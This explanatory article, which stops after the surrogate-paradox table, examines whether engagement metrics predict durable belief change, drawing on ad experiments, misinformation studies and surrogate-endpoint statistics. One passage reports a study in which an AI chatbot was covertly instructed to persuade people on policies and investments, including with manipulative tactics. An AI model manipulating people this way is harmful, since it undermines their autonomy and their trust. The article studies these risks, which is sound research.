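# Engagement metrics and durable belief change as optimization targets

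## What do engagement signals record, and what counts as durable belief change?

Companies that run social media platforms, video sites and AI chatbots record engagement signals, such as what users click, how long they watch, whether they write back and whether they return the next day. Companies use these signals to decide what people see next. In engagement-based ranking, for example, a platform predicts how likely a user is to act on each available post and puts the posts with the highest predicted likelihood at the top. A system's optimization target is the quantity that a company trains or selects the system to increase. Engagement is a convenient target because companies already record it.

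Attention capture means getting and holding someone's time. Changing what they believe is a separate result, and a much harder one to observe. A person can watch political videos for an hour without changing their opinions, or change their mind after ten seconds of one. Whether a system that learns only from attention capture also gets better at changing beliefs depends on what each measurement detects.

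### One video, two measurements

Suppose a campaign group makes a 40-second video arguing that drivers should pay to enter the city centre. (The example is invented.) A platform shows it once to each of 100,000 people, which makes 100,000 impressions. It runs for 7 seconds on average, and 10,000 people watch to the end. Some 2,500 click through to the group's page, 1,500 press "like", 500 share the video and 300 write a reply. The next day, 61,000 of the 100,000 open the app again. The platform has most of these figures within minutes, and the last one within a day or so, without asking anyone a question.

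The group also wants to know whether the video changes minds. It recruits 20,000 residents through a survey company and randomly assigns half to watch the video and half to watch one about cooking. That day, 46% of those who saw the group's video support the charge, compared with 42% of those who didn't. A month later, after a week of local news coverage about smog, the group asks everyone again. Support is now 49% among those who saw the video and 47.5% among those who didn't.

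So the video's effect was 4 percentage points on the day and 1.5 points a month later, even though the smog raised support among its viewers in between. The 1.5-point effect is only just detectable. With 10,000 people on each side, the gap has a standard error (its typical random variation) of about 0.7 points. With 1,000 on each side, the standard error would be 2.2 points, larger than the effect the group is looking for.

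### What each signal records

| Signal | Act it records | When it arrives | In the example | States of mind that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Opening a link or the rest of a post | Seconds | 2.5% of people | Interest, disbelief, a misleading headline, a slip of the thumb |
| Watch time | How long the video ran on screen | While it plays | Everyone, 7 seconds on average | Absorption, outrage, confusion, a phone left on the table |
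| Reaction | Pressing "like" or a similar button | Seconds to minutes | 1.5% | Agreement, loyalty to the speaker, amusement |
| Share | Passing the post on | Minutes to days | 0.5% | Endorsement, alarm, mockery |
| Reply | Writing back | Minutes to hours | 0.3% | Agreement, anger, confusion, a wish for company |
| Retention | Coming back after a stated number of days | Days to weeks | 61% after one day | Enjoyment, habit, boredom, a message from a friend |

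Watch time exists for every impression, so a system that learns from it has 100,000 examples where one that learns from replies has 300. Replies can be scarce even when someone pays for them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the bot.

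The text of a reply may show what the person thinks, but the reply count doesn't, because "what do you mean?" and "you've convinced me" each add one. Retention has another weakness, because it measures returns to the whole app. Most of the 61,000 people who came back would have done so without the video, so the platform needs a separate comparison group to attribute any of those visits to it.

Some signals mostly reflect which side a person was already on. For *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built an imitation social network and filled it with real posts by British election candidates and American senators, half from the left and half from the right. The site cut off every post after about 100 characters, so participants had to click "Read more" to see the rest. They scrolled for two minutes in one British and three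 American studies. Across the four studies combined, a participant one standard deviation further right (a typical distance from the average on a left–right scale) had about 8% higher odds of expanding a right-wing post relative to a left-wing one. For likes and shares, the odds were nearly twice as high. People read posts from the other side a good deal more than they liked or shared them. Barrie and colleagues note that the gap may be smaller on real platforms, where names and pictures can make a post's politics more obvious before anyone clicks. Still, a "like" on the congestion video is decent evidence that the person already favoured the charge, but poor evidence that the video had any effect.

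### Belief, attitude and behavior

Psychologists distinguish beliefs, attitudes and behavior, which people lump together in everyday talk about "changing minds." Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, define a belief as a person's subjective probability that an object has some attribute or connection, for example that the charge would shorten journeys. An attitude is an evaluation, such as being for or against the charge. Behavior is what the person overtly does.

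A change in one passes only partly into the next. Albarracín and colleagues set out a formula for how a premise A feeds a conclusion C:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A)

Suppose a viewer would give a probability of 0.7 to the charge being a good thing if it would shorten journeys, and 0.3 if it would not. If the video raises the viewer's confidence that the charge would shorten journeys from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability that the charge is a good thing rises from 0.46 to 0.54. The factual belief shifts by 20 points but the conclusion shifts by only 8, because the viewer has other reasons for and against the charge. A researcher who asks about journey times will therefore report a bigger effect than one who asks about the policy, even with the same video and viewers.

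Attitudes also predict behavior only partly. The average correlation between the two across studies is 0.52, which Albarracín and colleagues call fairly good prediction. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation in behavior that attitudes account for, which is roughly a quarter.

That is a reason to measure belief and behavior separately, as the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) does. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India rated a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some then talked with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, while the rest read cards that also argued for one side. Everyone gave a second rating and then had the chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of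 their payment. The organizations behind these offers were fictitious, which participants learned afterwards.

On public policy, when the model was assigned a side to argue but not instructed to use manipulative tactics, 46% of the people who started out opposed switched sides, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. Signatures on a petition for the favoured side went from 34% with cards to 39% with the model. Donations were 12% with cards and 15% with the model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern of actions reversed in the investment task, where the model got more people to stake money on their chosen strategy (60% against 52%) but had no detectable effect on the milder step of asking to see a financial adviser. Neither kind of action could have been predicted from the belief scores or from the other kind of action.

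### Why the comparison group, and why the wait

Without its control group, the campaign in the example would have attributed the smog's effect to the video. Comparing people who chose to watch with people who scrolled past is no better, because the two groups differed beforehand. Albarracín and colleagues report a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which people preferred information that agreed with their views, with an effect of 0.36 standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely answers spread, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a 5-point change is 0.2 SD. Deciding by lot who watches the video prevents self-selection, so on average the two groups differ only in what they watched.

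The size of the measured effect also depends on what the control group sees. Akbulut and colleagues compared a persuasive model with persuasive cards, so their differences show what conversation added to one-sided reading. A comparison with people who had read nothing on the subject would measure the full effect of talking to the model, and would probably give larger numbers.

Chen and colleagues used a control group of that second kind. They had 5,198 people either watch an unrelated video, watch a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, or discuss the policy with a chatbot that made the same case. Right afterwards, support for the policy was about 13 percentage points higher in both persuasion groups than in the group that saw the unrelated video. Five weeks later, the difference was about 5 points. Only this 5-point difference is durable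 belief change, meaning a difference that the message caused and that is still present when measured later.

How much of the effect lasted depends on the measure. Based on the number of people who supported the tuition policy, a little under 40% of the effect remained. On an average of three related questions, each answered on a five-point scale, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points, so nearly 60% remained. About a third of the participants had also dropped out by the later measurement. If people the chatbot annoyed were more likely to leave, the later comparison would overstate the chatbot's lasting effect, so the researchers tested whether dropout differed between the groups. Akbulut and colleagues took all their measurements in one session, so it is unknown whether any of the belief change they found was durable.

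### Persuasion, belief strengthening and unplanned change

Persuasion moves people toward a position the persuader has chosen. The congestion video is an attempt at persuasion because the group knew before filming which answer it wanted and can score the survey against that answer.

Belief strengthening makes people hold their existing views more firmly, and it doesn't require a chosen position. Imagine a feed that shows videos in favour of the charge to its supporters and videos against it to its opponents. A viewer who began at 60 out of 100 ends at 75, and one who began at 40 ends at 25. Their average stays at 50, so a survey that compares averages between viewers and a control group would miss both shifts. To detect them, researchers have to record where each person started, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Among participants who began neutral or already on the model's side of a policy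 question, 55% moved at least halfway to the end of the scale after talking with it, against 47% of the card readers. The model had a chosen side in that study, so this strengthening was also persuasion. Ratings can also miss changes in certainty, meaning a person's confidence in their own attitude. Certainty is distinct from how extreme the attitude is, and it makes people harder to persuade later.

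The remaining possibility is that beliefs shift as a side effect, in a direction nobody chose. Repetition alone can cause this. In a meta-analysis that Albarracín and colleagues describe, each additional exposure to something raised people's liking for it by 0.17 points on a 100-point scale, with signs that the effect reverses after many exposures. A feed that keeps showing the mayor's face because people stop to look at it could make people like the mayor slightly more. Repeatedly expressing an attitude can also make it more extreme, so a heated comment thread may harden the views of the people writing in it. Unplanned change is the hardest of the three to measure, because researchers have to guess which beliefs to ask about. Even a careful survey about the congestion charge would miss a change in how people feel about the mayor.

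### From exposure to action

The psychologist William McGuire broke persuasion into a sequence of steps that many public health campaigns still use for planning. Zhao, Toronjo and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies*, sort the steps into two stages. Reception covers exposure, attention, interest, comprehension and acquiring knowledge. Yielding covers attitude change, memory, retrieving the memory, deciding, acting, and reinforcing and consolidating the new habit. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a planning document from a health campaign, warns that some of the audience drops out at every stage.

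Most engagement signals record the early steps in this sequence from exposure to action. An impression records exposure, watch time roughly records attention, and a click records interest. Comprehension can be detected only by reading the replies, and attitude change and memory aren't recorded at all. Reactions, shares and replies are actions, but they don't show that the steps in between took place, because someone who already agreed with the message can press "like" without going through them. Retention doesn't correspond to a step for any single message, but it matters because people who come back can be exposed to the next one.

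Chen and colleagues use a shorter version, taken from the political scientist John Zaller: a person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Laboratory studies usually measure only acceptance, since participants have agreed to watch. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness* observes that the research setting, rather than the material, often produces the attention in such studies. The congestion survey also measured only acceptance. Its 4 points apply to people who saw the whole video, and on the platform only 10,000 of 100,000 did. If those 10,000 respond as the survey participants did, and the rest do not respond at all, the video gains 400 supporters on the day and keeps 150 after a month.

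Now suppose the group re-edits the video to open with an insult aimed at drivers. The number of people who watch to the end doubles to 20,000, and replies triple. But according to research that Albarracín and colleagues cite, insults tend to make people's existing attitudes more extreme, so suppose the same-day effect also falls from 4 points to 1.5. The new version then wins 300 supporters, down from 400, even though every engagement signal has improved.

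The re-edit is invented, but some real evidence suggests that tactics can backfire at the acceptance step. In the conversations that Akbulut and colleagues analyzed, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less movement toward the model's side, while maligning other people or groups was correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

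Because acceptance is slow and expensive to measure, some researchers instead ask viewers how effective a message seemed. Zhao and colleagues built a six-question scale of this kind for staff training, assuming that good reactions predict real impact. The scale did predict several outcomes, but those outcomes were also survey answers from the trainees. Chen and colleagues hold that perceived and actual persuasiveness rarely correlate, and they criticize OpenAI for rating the persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly on how persuasive its messages seemed to raters. Other researchers use engagement as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the quantity that matters. *Application of McGuire's Model to Weight Management Messages* set out to study how persuasive a trial's Facebook posts were by looking for what the more engaging posts had in common.

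Machine learning can turn such a proxy into a training signal. A developer collects past posts or chatbot answers and the signal each one drew, then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the signal for new ones. The developer uses these predictions to pick the highest-scoring of several candidates or to adjust the system so that its outputs score higher. If the signal is a count of replies, an angry reply raises the score as much as a reply from someone who was persuaded, so the system learns to persuade only to the extent that messages that draw replies also change minds.

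## Do the messages that win attention also change minds?

A system that selects messages for engagement will also favor persuasive ones only if more engaging messages tend to be more persuasive. Testing this requires measuring both how much activity each message draws on a platform and how far it moves opinion in a randomized experiment. The correlation between the two measurements across messages, a number between −1 and +1, then shows how closely they are related. Researchers rarely collect both. *Multi-element Persuasion in Social Media Health Communication* (2026), for example, compares health posts by their likes, comments and shares, and acknowledges that these do not directly measure changes in attitude or behavior. Two of the direct comparisons come from people who make political ads for the American left.

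### Eighteen videos on Facebook

Before the 2018 midterm elections, the media research nonprofit Harmony Labs promoted 18 progressive videos on Facebook, on subjects from immigration to tax reform, and recorded clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. Nathaniel Lubin, who had run the Obama White House's digital office, designed the experiments with Peter Koechley, a founder of the viral-content site Upworthy. Lubin said in Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* that they cared most about viewing time, because a video that nobody watches can't have any effect.

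The testing company Swayable then recruited 10,000 people who resembled the Facebook audiences. For each video, one group watched it and a control group watched something unrelated, such as a warning about texting while driving. Both groups said how much they agreed with the video's points and whether they would act on them. Swayable plotted persuasion against engagement for dozens of video-audience pairs and found no correlation, according to its *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think*. Lubin said the videos that did best overall were neither the most engaging nor the most persuasive.

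Two of the videos dealt with DACA, the program that shields from deportation people who were brought to the United States illegally as children. "Heartache," one of the most engaging, showed crying children separated from their parents and blamed "Donald Trump's America." The most conservative people who watched it supported DACA less than the control group did. "What Would You Do?" showed a woman watching another video about the debate, with sarcasm, emojis and pop culture references. It drew far less engagement but raised support even among the most conservative viewers. Swayable, which sells persuasion tests, chose this pair as an illustration, and its account of the experiment ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. The results for the most conservative viewers also rest on only a fraction of each group.

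### What five ads can establish

In 2020 Priorities USA, a Democratic political spending group, wanted to know whether popularity on Twitter could replace ad testing. It took five ads by the Lincoln Project, an anti-Trump group whose founders included former Republican operatives, and showed each to 683 respondents. A control group saw no ad. Everyone then said whether they would vote and for whom.

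TheWrap's *Lincoln Project Ads Failed to Turn Battleground State Republicans Into Biden Voters* reported that the more viral an ad was, the less likely it was to persuade a swing-state voter. Fox News, relaying a Daily Beast report, put the correlation between persuasion and Twitter likes and retweets at −0.3. "Bounty," the most viral of the five Lincoln Project ads with 116,000 retweets, persuaded least.

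Five ads are too few to support that conclusion. The margin of error on a correlation r is usually calculated by converting r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of ads. Here z is −0.31 and the standard error is 0.71. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.93 to +0.79. The method is approximate with so few ads, but the data are clearly compatible with either a strong positive or a strong negative relationship, so even the sign is unknown. Surveying more people about the same five ads would measure each ad better, but n would still be five.

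Swayable's 18 videos provide only slightly better evidence. A correlation of exactly zero across 18 videos has a 95% interval of about −0.47 to +0.47. Error in the persuasion scores also tends to pull the measured correlation toward zero. If Swayable divided its 10,000 people evenly, about 280 watched each video and another 280 served as its control group. On a yes-or-no question, each video's measured effect would then have a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points.

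Suppose the videos' true effects differ by much less than that, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Real differences would then account for only 18.5% of the variance in the measured scores (2² out of 2² + 4.2²), and the expected correlation would shrink to √0.185, or 43%, of its true size. A true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 18 videos. The 2-point figure is an assumption, but small differences are normal. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, an analysis of experiments that compared alternative versions of a message, found these differences to be small and highly variable.

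Swayable's test therefore gives campaigners no reason to trust engagement as a proxy for persuasion, but it doesn't rule out a moderate link. Even a modest link could matter when a system chooses among thousands of messages.

### Engaged and persuadable audiences

Reed Galen, a Lincoln Project founder, accepted the Priorities USA findings. He told the Daily Beast that the ads that drew the most attention were meant for an "audience of one", Donald Trump, whom the group hoped to anger and distract. The group often didn't post its ads for battleground states on Twitter. Another founder, Rick Wilson, maintained that the group had moved voters in five swing states, according to Mediaite's *Despite Going Viral For Brutally Mocking Trump*.

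The two measurements came from different people. The retweets came from Twitter users, including the group's 2.7 million followers, while Priorities USA surveyed voters it considered persuadable. Its analytics director, Nick Ahamed, acknowledged that the ads worked better at motivating people already inclined to vote for Biden. That may be valuable to a campaign, but it is closer to strengthening beliefs than to changing them, and it won't show up in a count of people who switch sides.

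The same problem arises when both measurements come from one audience. Barrie and colleagues found that likes and shares come disproportionately from people who already agree with a message, and those people can't become new supporters.

Different signals can also favour different sides of an issue. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) advertised posts about racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users. In strongly Democratic areas, about 10% of the people reached left a reaction such as a like, compared with 7.5% in strongly Republican areas. Comments were more common in the Republican areas, at 1.3% compared with 0.8% in the Democratic ones. Supportive comments stayed near 0.3% everywhere, so the additional comments in Republican areas were mostly hostile. A system trained on reactions would have learned to show these posts to people who agreed with them, and one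 trained on comments to people who objected. In an article for ProMarket, Donati and Song add that men were much more likely than women to comment, so the visible discussion also overrepresented men.

### When disagreement draws the clicks

Donati and Song then used those comments in an experiment with Color of Change, a racial justice organization. They showed the same ad about environmental justice to just over a million new Facebook users. Some saw it with no comments, while others could open a thread with two supportive comments, two opposing ones or one of each. Software hid every new comment so that the threads stayed as assigned. The researchers set the ad to reach as many people as possible, rather than those likely to engage, because otherwise Facebook might have shown the four versions to different kinds of people.

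Facebook doesn't report what users believe, so Donati and Song ran a separate experiment with 3,868 survey participants. Each looked at three posts with no comments, supportive comments or opposing comments, then answered questions about Color of Change and racial issues. Participants could also pledge part of a $100 lottery prize to the organization if they won.

| Outcome | No comments | Change with supportive comments | Change with opposing comments |
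|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: opened the post | 0.254% | +0.049 points | +0.048 points |
| Facebook: reacted, commented or shared | 0.020% | No detectable change | +0.009 points |
| Facebook: clicked the link | 0.228% | No detectable change | +0.034 points |
| Survey: attitudes toward the organization and its issues | Baseline | No detectable change | −0.12 SD |
| Survey: pledged a donation | 73% | No detectable change | −5.3 points |

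Reactions, comments and shares rose by 43% and link clicks by 15% with opposing comments, while the number of donors fell by 7%. The Facebook increases are small in absolute terms because so few people respond to ads. Among the roughly 265,000 people assigned to the opposing thread, the increases amount to about 24 additional interactions and 90 additional link clicks.

Opposing comments changed minds in the commenters' favor while also raising engagement with the ad. The organization that paid for the ad therefore gained engagement but lost persuasion, and its advertising dashboard would have shown only the gain.

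The survey and Facebook results aren't fully comparable. Survey participants saw the comments under each post, whereas Facebook users had to open the post first, and only about 3 in 1,000 did. Most people who received the ad therefore never read the comments that lowered support in the survey. Donati and Song also measured attitudes in the same session, so the 0.12 SD effect may not have lasted.

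Anger is a common explanation for results like these, since angry people write replies. It fits the first campaign, in which nearly 80% of comments from Republican areas were negative, better than it fits the experiment. In the survey, opposing comments made Democrats angrier and more annoyed than supportive ones did, by over one standard deviation, but made Republicans less so. Yet the share of people donating fell by 6% among Democrats and 13% among Republicans. On Facebook, the opposing thread had its clearest effects in Republican areas, and nearly all the additional interactions supported the original post. Perhaps some readers who agreed with the ad defended it. Donati and Song favour the explanation that a comment contradicting the post stands out and draws people into the thread, where they then give more weight to the comments and less to the post.

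### Sharing and believing

Sharing a message seems like stronger evidence of belief than clicking on it, because the person is putting their name to it. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) tested whether sharing reflects belief. In March 2020, they showed 853 American social media users 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus, presented as Facebook posts. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it.

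Participants could often tell true headlines from false ones when asked to. Whether a headline was true shifted accuracy judgments by 0.66 SD, but willingness to share by only 0.12 SD. Thirty-two percent more people were willing to share the false headlines than rated them accurate.

*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share was 0.34 for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Among participants first reminded about accuracy, for instance by rating the accuracy of one unrelated headline, willingness to share false headlines was lower, at 0.31, while the figure for true ones was almost the same. The reminders contained no information about whether any particular headline was true, so sharing can evidently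 change because people are thinking about something different, without new evidence about the claim itself.

These experiments show that a share is weak evidence that the sharer believes the message. They don't measure persuasion, because they recorded what people said they would share and what they already believed. Pennycook and Rand cite research in which simply seeing misinformation made people more likely to believe it later, so a headline that someone shares without believing it may still convince a friend.

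### Asking people what persuaded them

Researchers disagree about whether ratings of how persuasive a message seems can replace a randomized experiment. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) relies on such ratings and describes studies that link perceived to actual persuasiveness. Critics reply that many of these correlations are based on comparisons between people, but choosing an ad requires comparing ads.

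In an invented example, three people rate ad A at 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and their support rises by 0, 2 and 4 points. Another three rate ad B at 4, 6 and 8, and their support rises by 2, 4 and 6 points. Across all six people, higher ratings go with larger increases in support (a correlation of 0.66). But ad A has the higher average rating, at 7 against 6. Ad B raises support by an average of 4 points against ad A's 2, so choosing the higher-rated ad would mean choosing the less persuasive one.

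In a 2018 review, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined whether ratings of persuasiveness help in choosing between two messages. Across 151 pairs, the message that people rated as more persuasive was the more effective one 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. However, in a trial by Ma and colleagues, cited in the microtargeting study, vaping-prevention ads that seemed more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later.

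O'Keefe's distinction also applies to watch time. People who watch an ad to the end may well change their minds more than people who leave after three seconds, but this doesn't show that the ad with the longest average watch time changes the most minds.

Measured attitude change predicts behavior much better than these ratings predict attitude change. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behavior. That supports using randomized surveys like Swayable's to choose between ads, even though survey answers aren't votes. Professional judgment is a poor substitute for such tests. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes an experiment with 172 political messages in which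 campaign practitioners predicted persuasiveness no better than ordinary people.

### When the click is the goal

The case for optimizing engagement is stronger when reach matters more than the effect on each person, as *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues. The total change in opinion is the number of people reached times the average change in each, so a message that reaches ten times as many people can achieve more than one that is three times as persuasive. Greater reach helps only if the average effect is in the intended direction. Based on Swayable's results, showing "Heartache" to more very conservative viewers would have further reduced support for DACA.

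Ads can also reach many people without a measurable effect on votes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized Florida ZIP codes to receive Democratic ads on Facebook and Instagram during the 2018 midterms. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times and watched them in full over 100,000 times. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85. The experiment found no evidence that the ads won votes, but it could not have detected a one-point effect, which can decide a close race.

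Engagement metrics are easiest to defend as a target in direct-response advertising, which asks people to act immediately, for example by donating, volunteering or signing up. The advertiser doesn't need to know whether anyone changed their mind, because a $20 donation from someone who already agreed is still a success. The platform or the campaign's own website can count donations, so if donations are what the campaign wants, a system can be trained on them directly instead of on a proxy.

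Clicks on a donation link can increase without a matching increase in donors. By Donati and Song's figures, opposing comments brought 15% more people to the link but made people 7% less likely to donate. If the additional visitors are as likely to donate as the rest, the organization still gets about 6.5% more donors (1.148 × 0.928 = 1.065). But the comments drew relatively more clicks from Republican areas, where visitors may be less willing to give. If the additional visitors are less than about half as likely to donate as the others, the organization gets more clicks but fewer donors.

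## How much persuasion can selection on engagement produce?

The correlation between how engaging messages are and how persuasive they are remains uncertain, but a short calculation shows what any given correlation would be worth. Suppose a campaign has n messages and publishes the most engaging one. Each message changes support among its viewers by some number of percentage points, with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ across messages. Let e be a message's engagement, in standard deviations above or below average. If engagement and persuasive effect are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and they relate to each other along a straight line with random scatter), the expected effect of a message with engagement e is

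μ + ρσe

where ρ is the correlation between the two. A message chosen at random has an expected effect of μ. The most engaging of n messages has an expected engagement of m(n), the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain from choosing it is therefore

gain = ρ × σ × m(n)

A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, puts m(n) at about 1.77 for 16 messages, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.87 for a million. If σ is 1 percentage point, the gains in points are:

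| Correlation with persuasive effect | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.53 | −0.97 | −1.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.18 | +0.32 | +0.49 |
| 0.7 (a noisy direct test of persuasion) | +1.24 | +2.27 | +3.41 |

The reported correlation between engagement and persuasion for the five Lincoln Project ads was −0.3. At that correlation, a campaign that picked the most engaging of 16 messages would do about half a point worse than one that picked at random. Swayable's 18 videos were compatible with correlations from about −0.47 to +0.47, so the effect of picking the most engaging message could range from a loss of 0.83 points to a gain of 0.83.

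The gain grows slowly with the number of messages to choose from. At a correlation of 0.1, the most engaging of a million messages beats a random one by 0.49 points. A campaign would gain 0.59 points by running the direct test on just three messages.

That test doesn't have to be precise. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) gives the correlation between a noisy measurement and the true value as 1/√(1 + r), where r is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true values. When the two variances are equal, the correlation is about 0.7. With a σ of 1 point and a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, making them equal takes about 2,500 respondents per message. The messages share a control group, whose random error shifts every score equally and so doesn't affect the ranking. With only 350 respondents per message, the correlation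 falls to 0.35, and the gain from picking the top scorer of 16 messages falls to 0.62 points. That is still more than three times the gain from selecting on engagement at a correlation of 0.1.

### How much real ads differ

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 617 video ads that left-leaning American campaigns tested with Swayable in 2018 and 2020. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, and the other four did the analysis. With random error removed, the SD of the ads' effects on vote choice was 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 points in 2020 races below the presidency and 0.3 points in the 2020 presidential race. (The article's text gives 1.5 for 2018, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.) A σ of 1 point is therefore realistic for some elections and high for others.

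On average, the SD was about half the mean effect. If engagement correlates with persuasion at 0.1, picking the most engaging of 16 such ads would make the campaign's ad about 9% more persuasive than average. Picking the winner of a direct test that correlates at 0.7 would make it 63% more persuasive. These percentages are more informative than the points because effects shrink outside surveys, by a factor of roughly 100 according to the estimate that Hewitt and colleagues use. The percentages hold outside surveys only if the differences between ads shrink in the same proportion, which nobody has tested.

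Direct tests cost money, whereas engagement data are free. At $2.50 per respondent, the price practitioners gave Hewitt and colleagues, testing 16 ads would cost $14,000 with 350 people per ad and $100,000 with 2,500. A useful test also costs more when the ads differ less in their effects. When σ is 0.3 points, as in the presidential race, testing 2,500 people per ad yields a correlation of only 0.29.

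### Reach times effect

The selection formula gives only the change per viewer. Total influence also depends on reach, which engagement-based ranking increases directly. A message that reaches 1,000,000 people and raises support by 0.1 percentage points wins over 1,000 people, while one that reaches 100,000 and raises support by 0.5 percentage points wins over 500. A platform that promotes the more widely seen message doubles the total influence, even though that message is a fifth as persuasive per viewer.

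Additional reach can even outweigh a negative correlation. Suppose the average message raises support by 1 point. At a correlation of −0.3, the most engaging of 16 messages raises support by only 0.47 points, but it still persuades more people than the average message if it reaches at least 2.2 times as many.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured both quantities for news about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook in early 2021. In randomized experiments described in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms health. The researchers then used ratings from other participants and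 a language-processing model to predict the effects of all 13,206 widely viewed links about the vaccine, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions more per view but drew only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. CIDRAP's *Study*, a University of Minnesota news report, cites estimates that flagged links lowered intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. One Chicago Tribune article, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination, drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

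A newspaper that reports a death isn't trying to talk readers out of vaccination, so its effect on their beliefs is probably unplanned. The size of the effect is less certain than the ranking. Allen, Watts and Rand tested only 130 headlines and predicted the effects of the rest, and their participants read the headlines in a survey instead of scrolling past them. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen calls their estimate that the unflagged links prevented about 3 million vaccinations "back-of-the-envelope". The view counts also don't separate the reach due to engagement-based ranking from the reach due to the large followings of mainstream news pages.

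### When an early signal can stand in for a later outcome

Medical researchers have long faced a similar measurement problem. A cancer trial may need years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers look for an earlier measurement, such as tumour size, to use as a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve their prediction. This means that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate.

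For watch time to meet this criterion, people who watched for 40 seconds would have to hold the same average opinion a month later no matter which video they had watched. That is implausible when the videos make different arguments, because an argument can change a viewer's mind without changing how long they watch.

Whether a surrogate works depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice points out that smoking histories could help compare educational programs for preventing lung cancer, since the programs work by getting people to smoke less, but would be useless for comparing drugs that prevent cancer in some other way. Similarly, watch time may be a fair guide when a campaign compares two times of day for posting the same video, as long as similar people watch at both times, but it is a poor guide for comparing two scripts.

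*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) makes the criterion easier to meet by combining several early measurements. Researchers use older records that contain both the early measurements and the eventual outcome to work out how to predict the outcome from the measurements. They then predict the outcome for everyone in a new experiment and compare the groups' average predictions. The method assumes that the experiment's groups are comparable, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurements, and that those measurements predict the outcome equally well in the old records and the new experiment.

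Athey and colleagues tested whether short-term data could predict the long-term effects of a job training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and used data from three other locations to predict them. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the actual long-term results.

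Early employment and later employment are the same kind of quantity. The equivalent for persuasion would be to survey people's opinions on the day they watch a video and use the answers to predict their opinions a month later. To build an index from clicks and watch time instead, a platform would need past data on what its users later believed, which engagement logs don't contain.

### The surrogate paradox

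An intervention can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome, even when people with better surrogate scores tend to have better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose the campaign for the congestion charge tests a more confrontational edit of its video, with these invented results:

| | Original | New edit |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who watch to the end | 50% | 70% |
| Support among those who finish | 60% | 50% |
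| Support among those who leave early | 40% | 35% |
| Support among all viewers | 50% | 45.5% |

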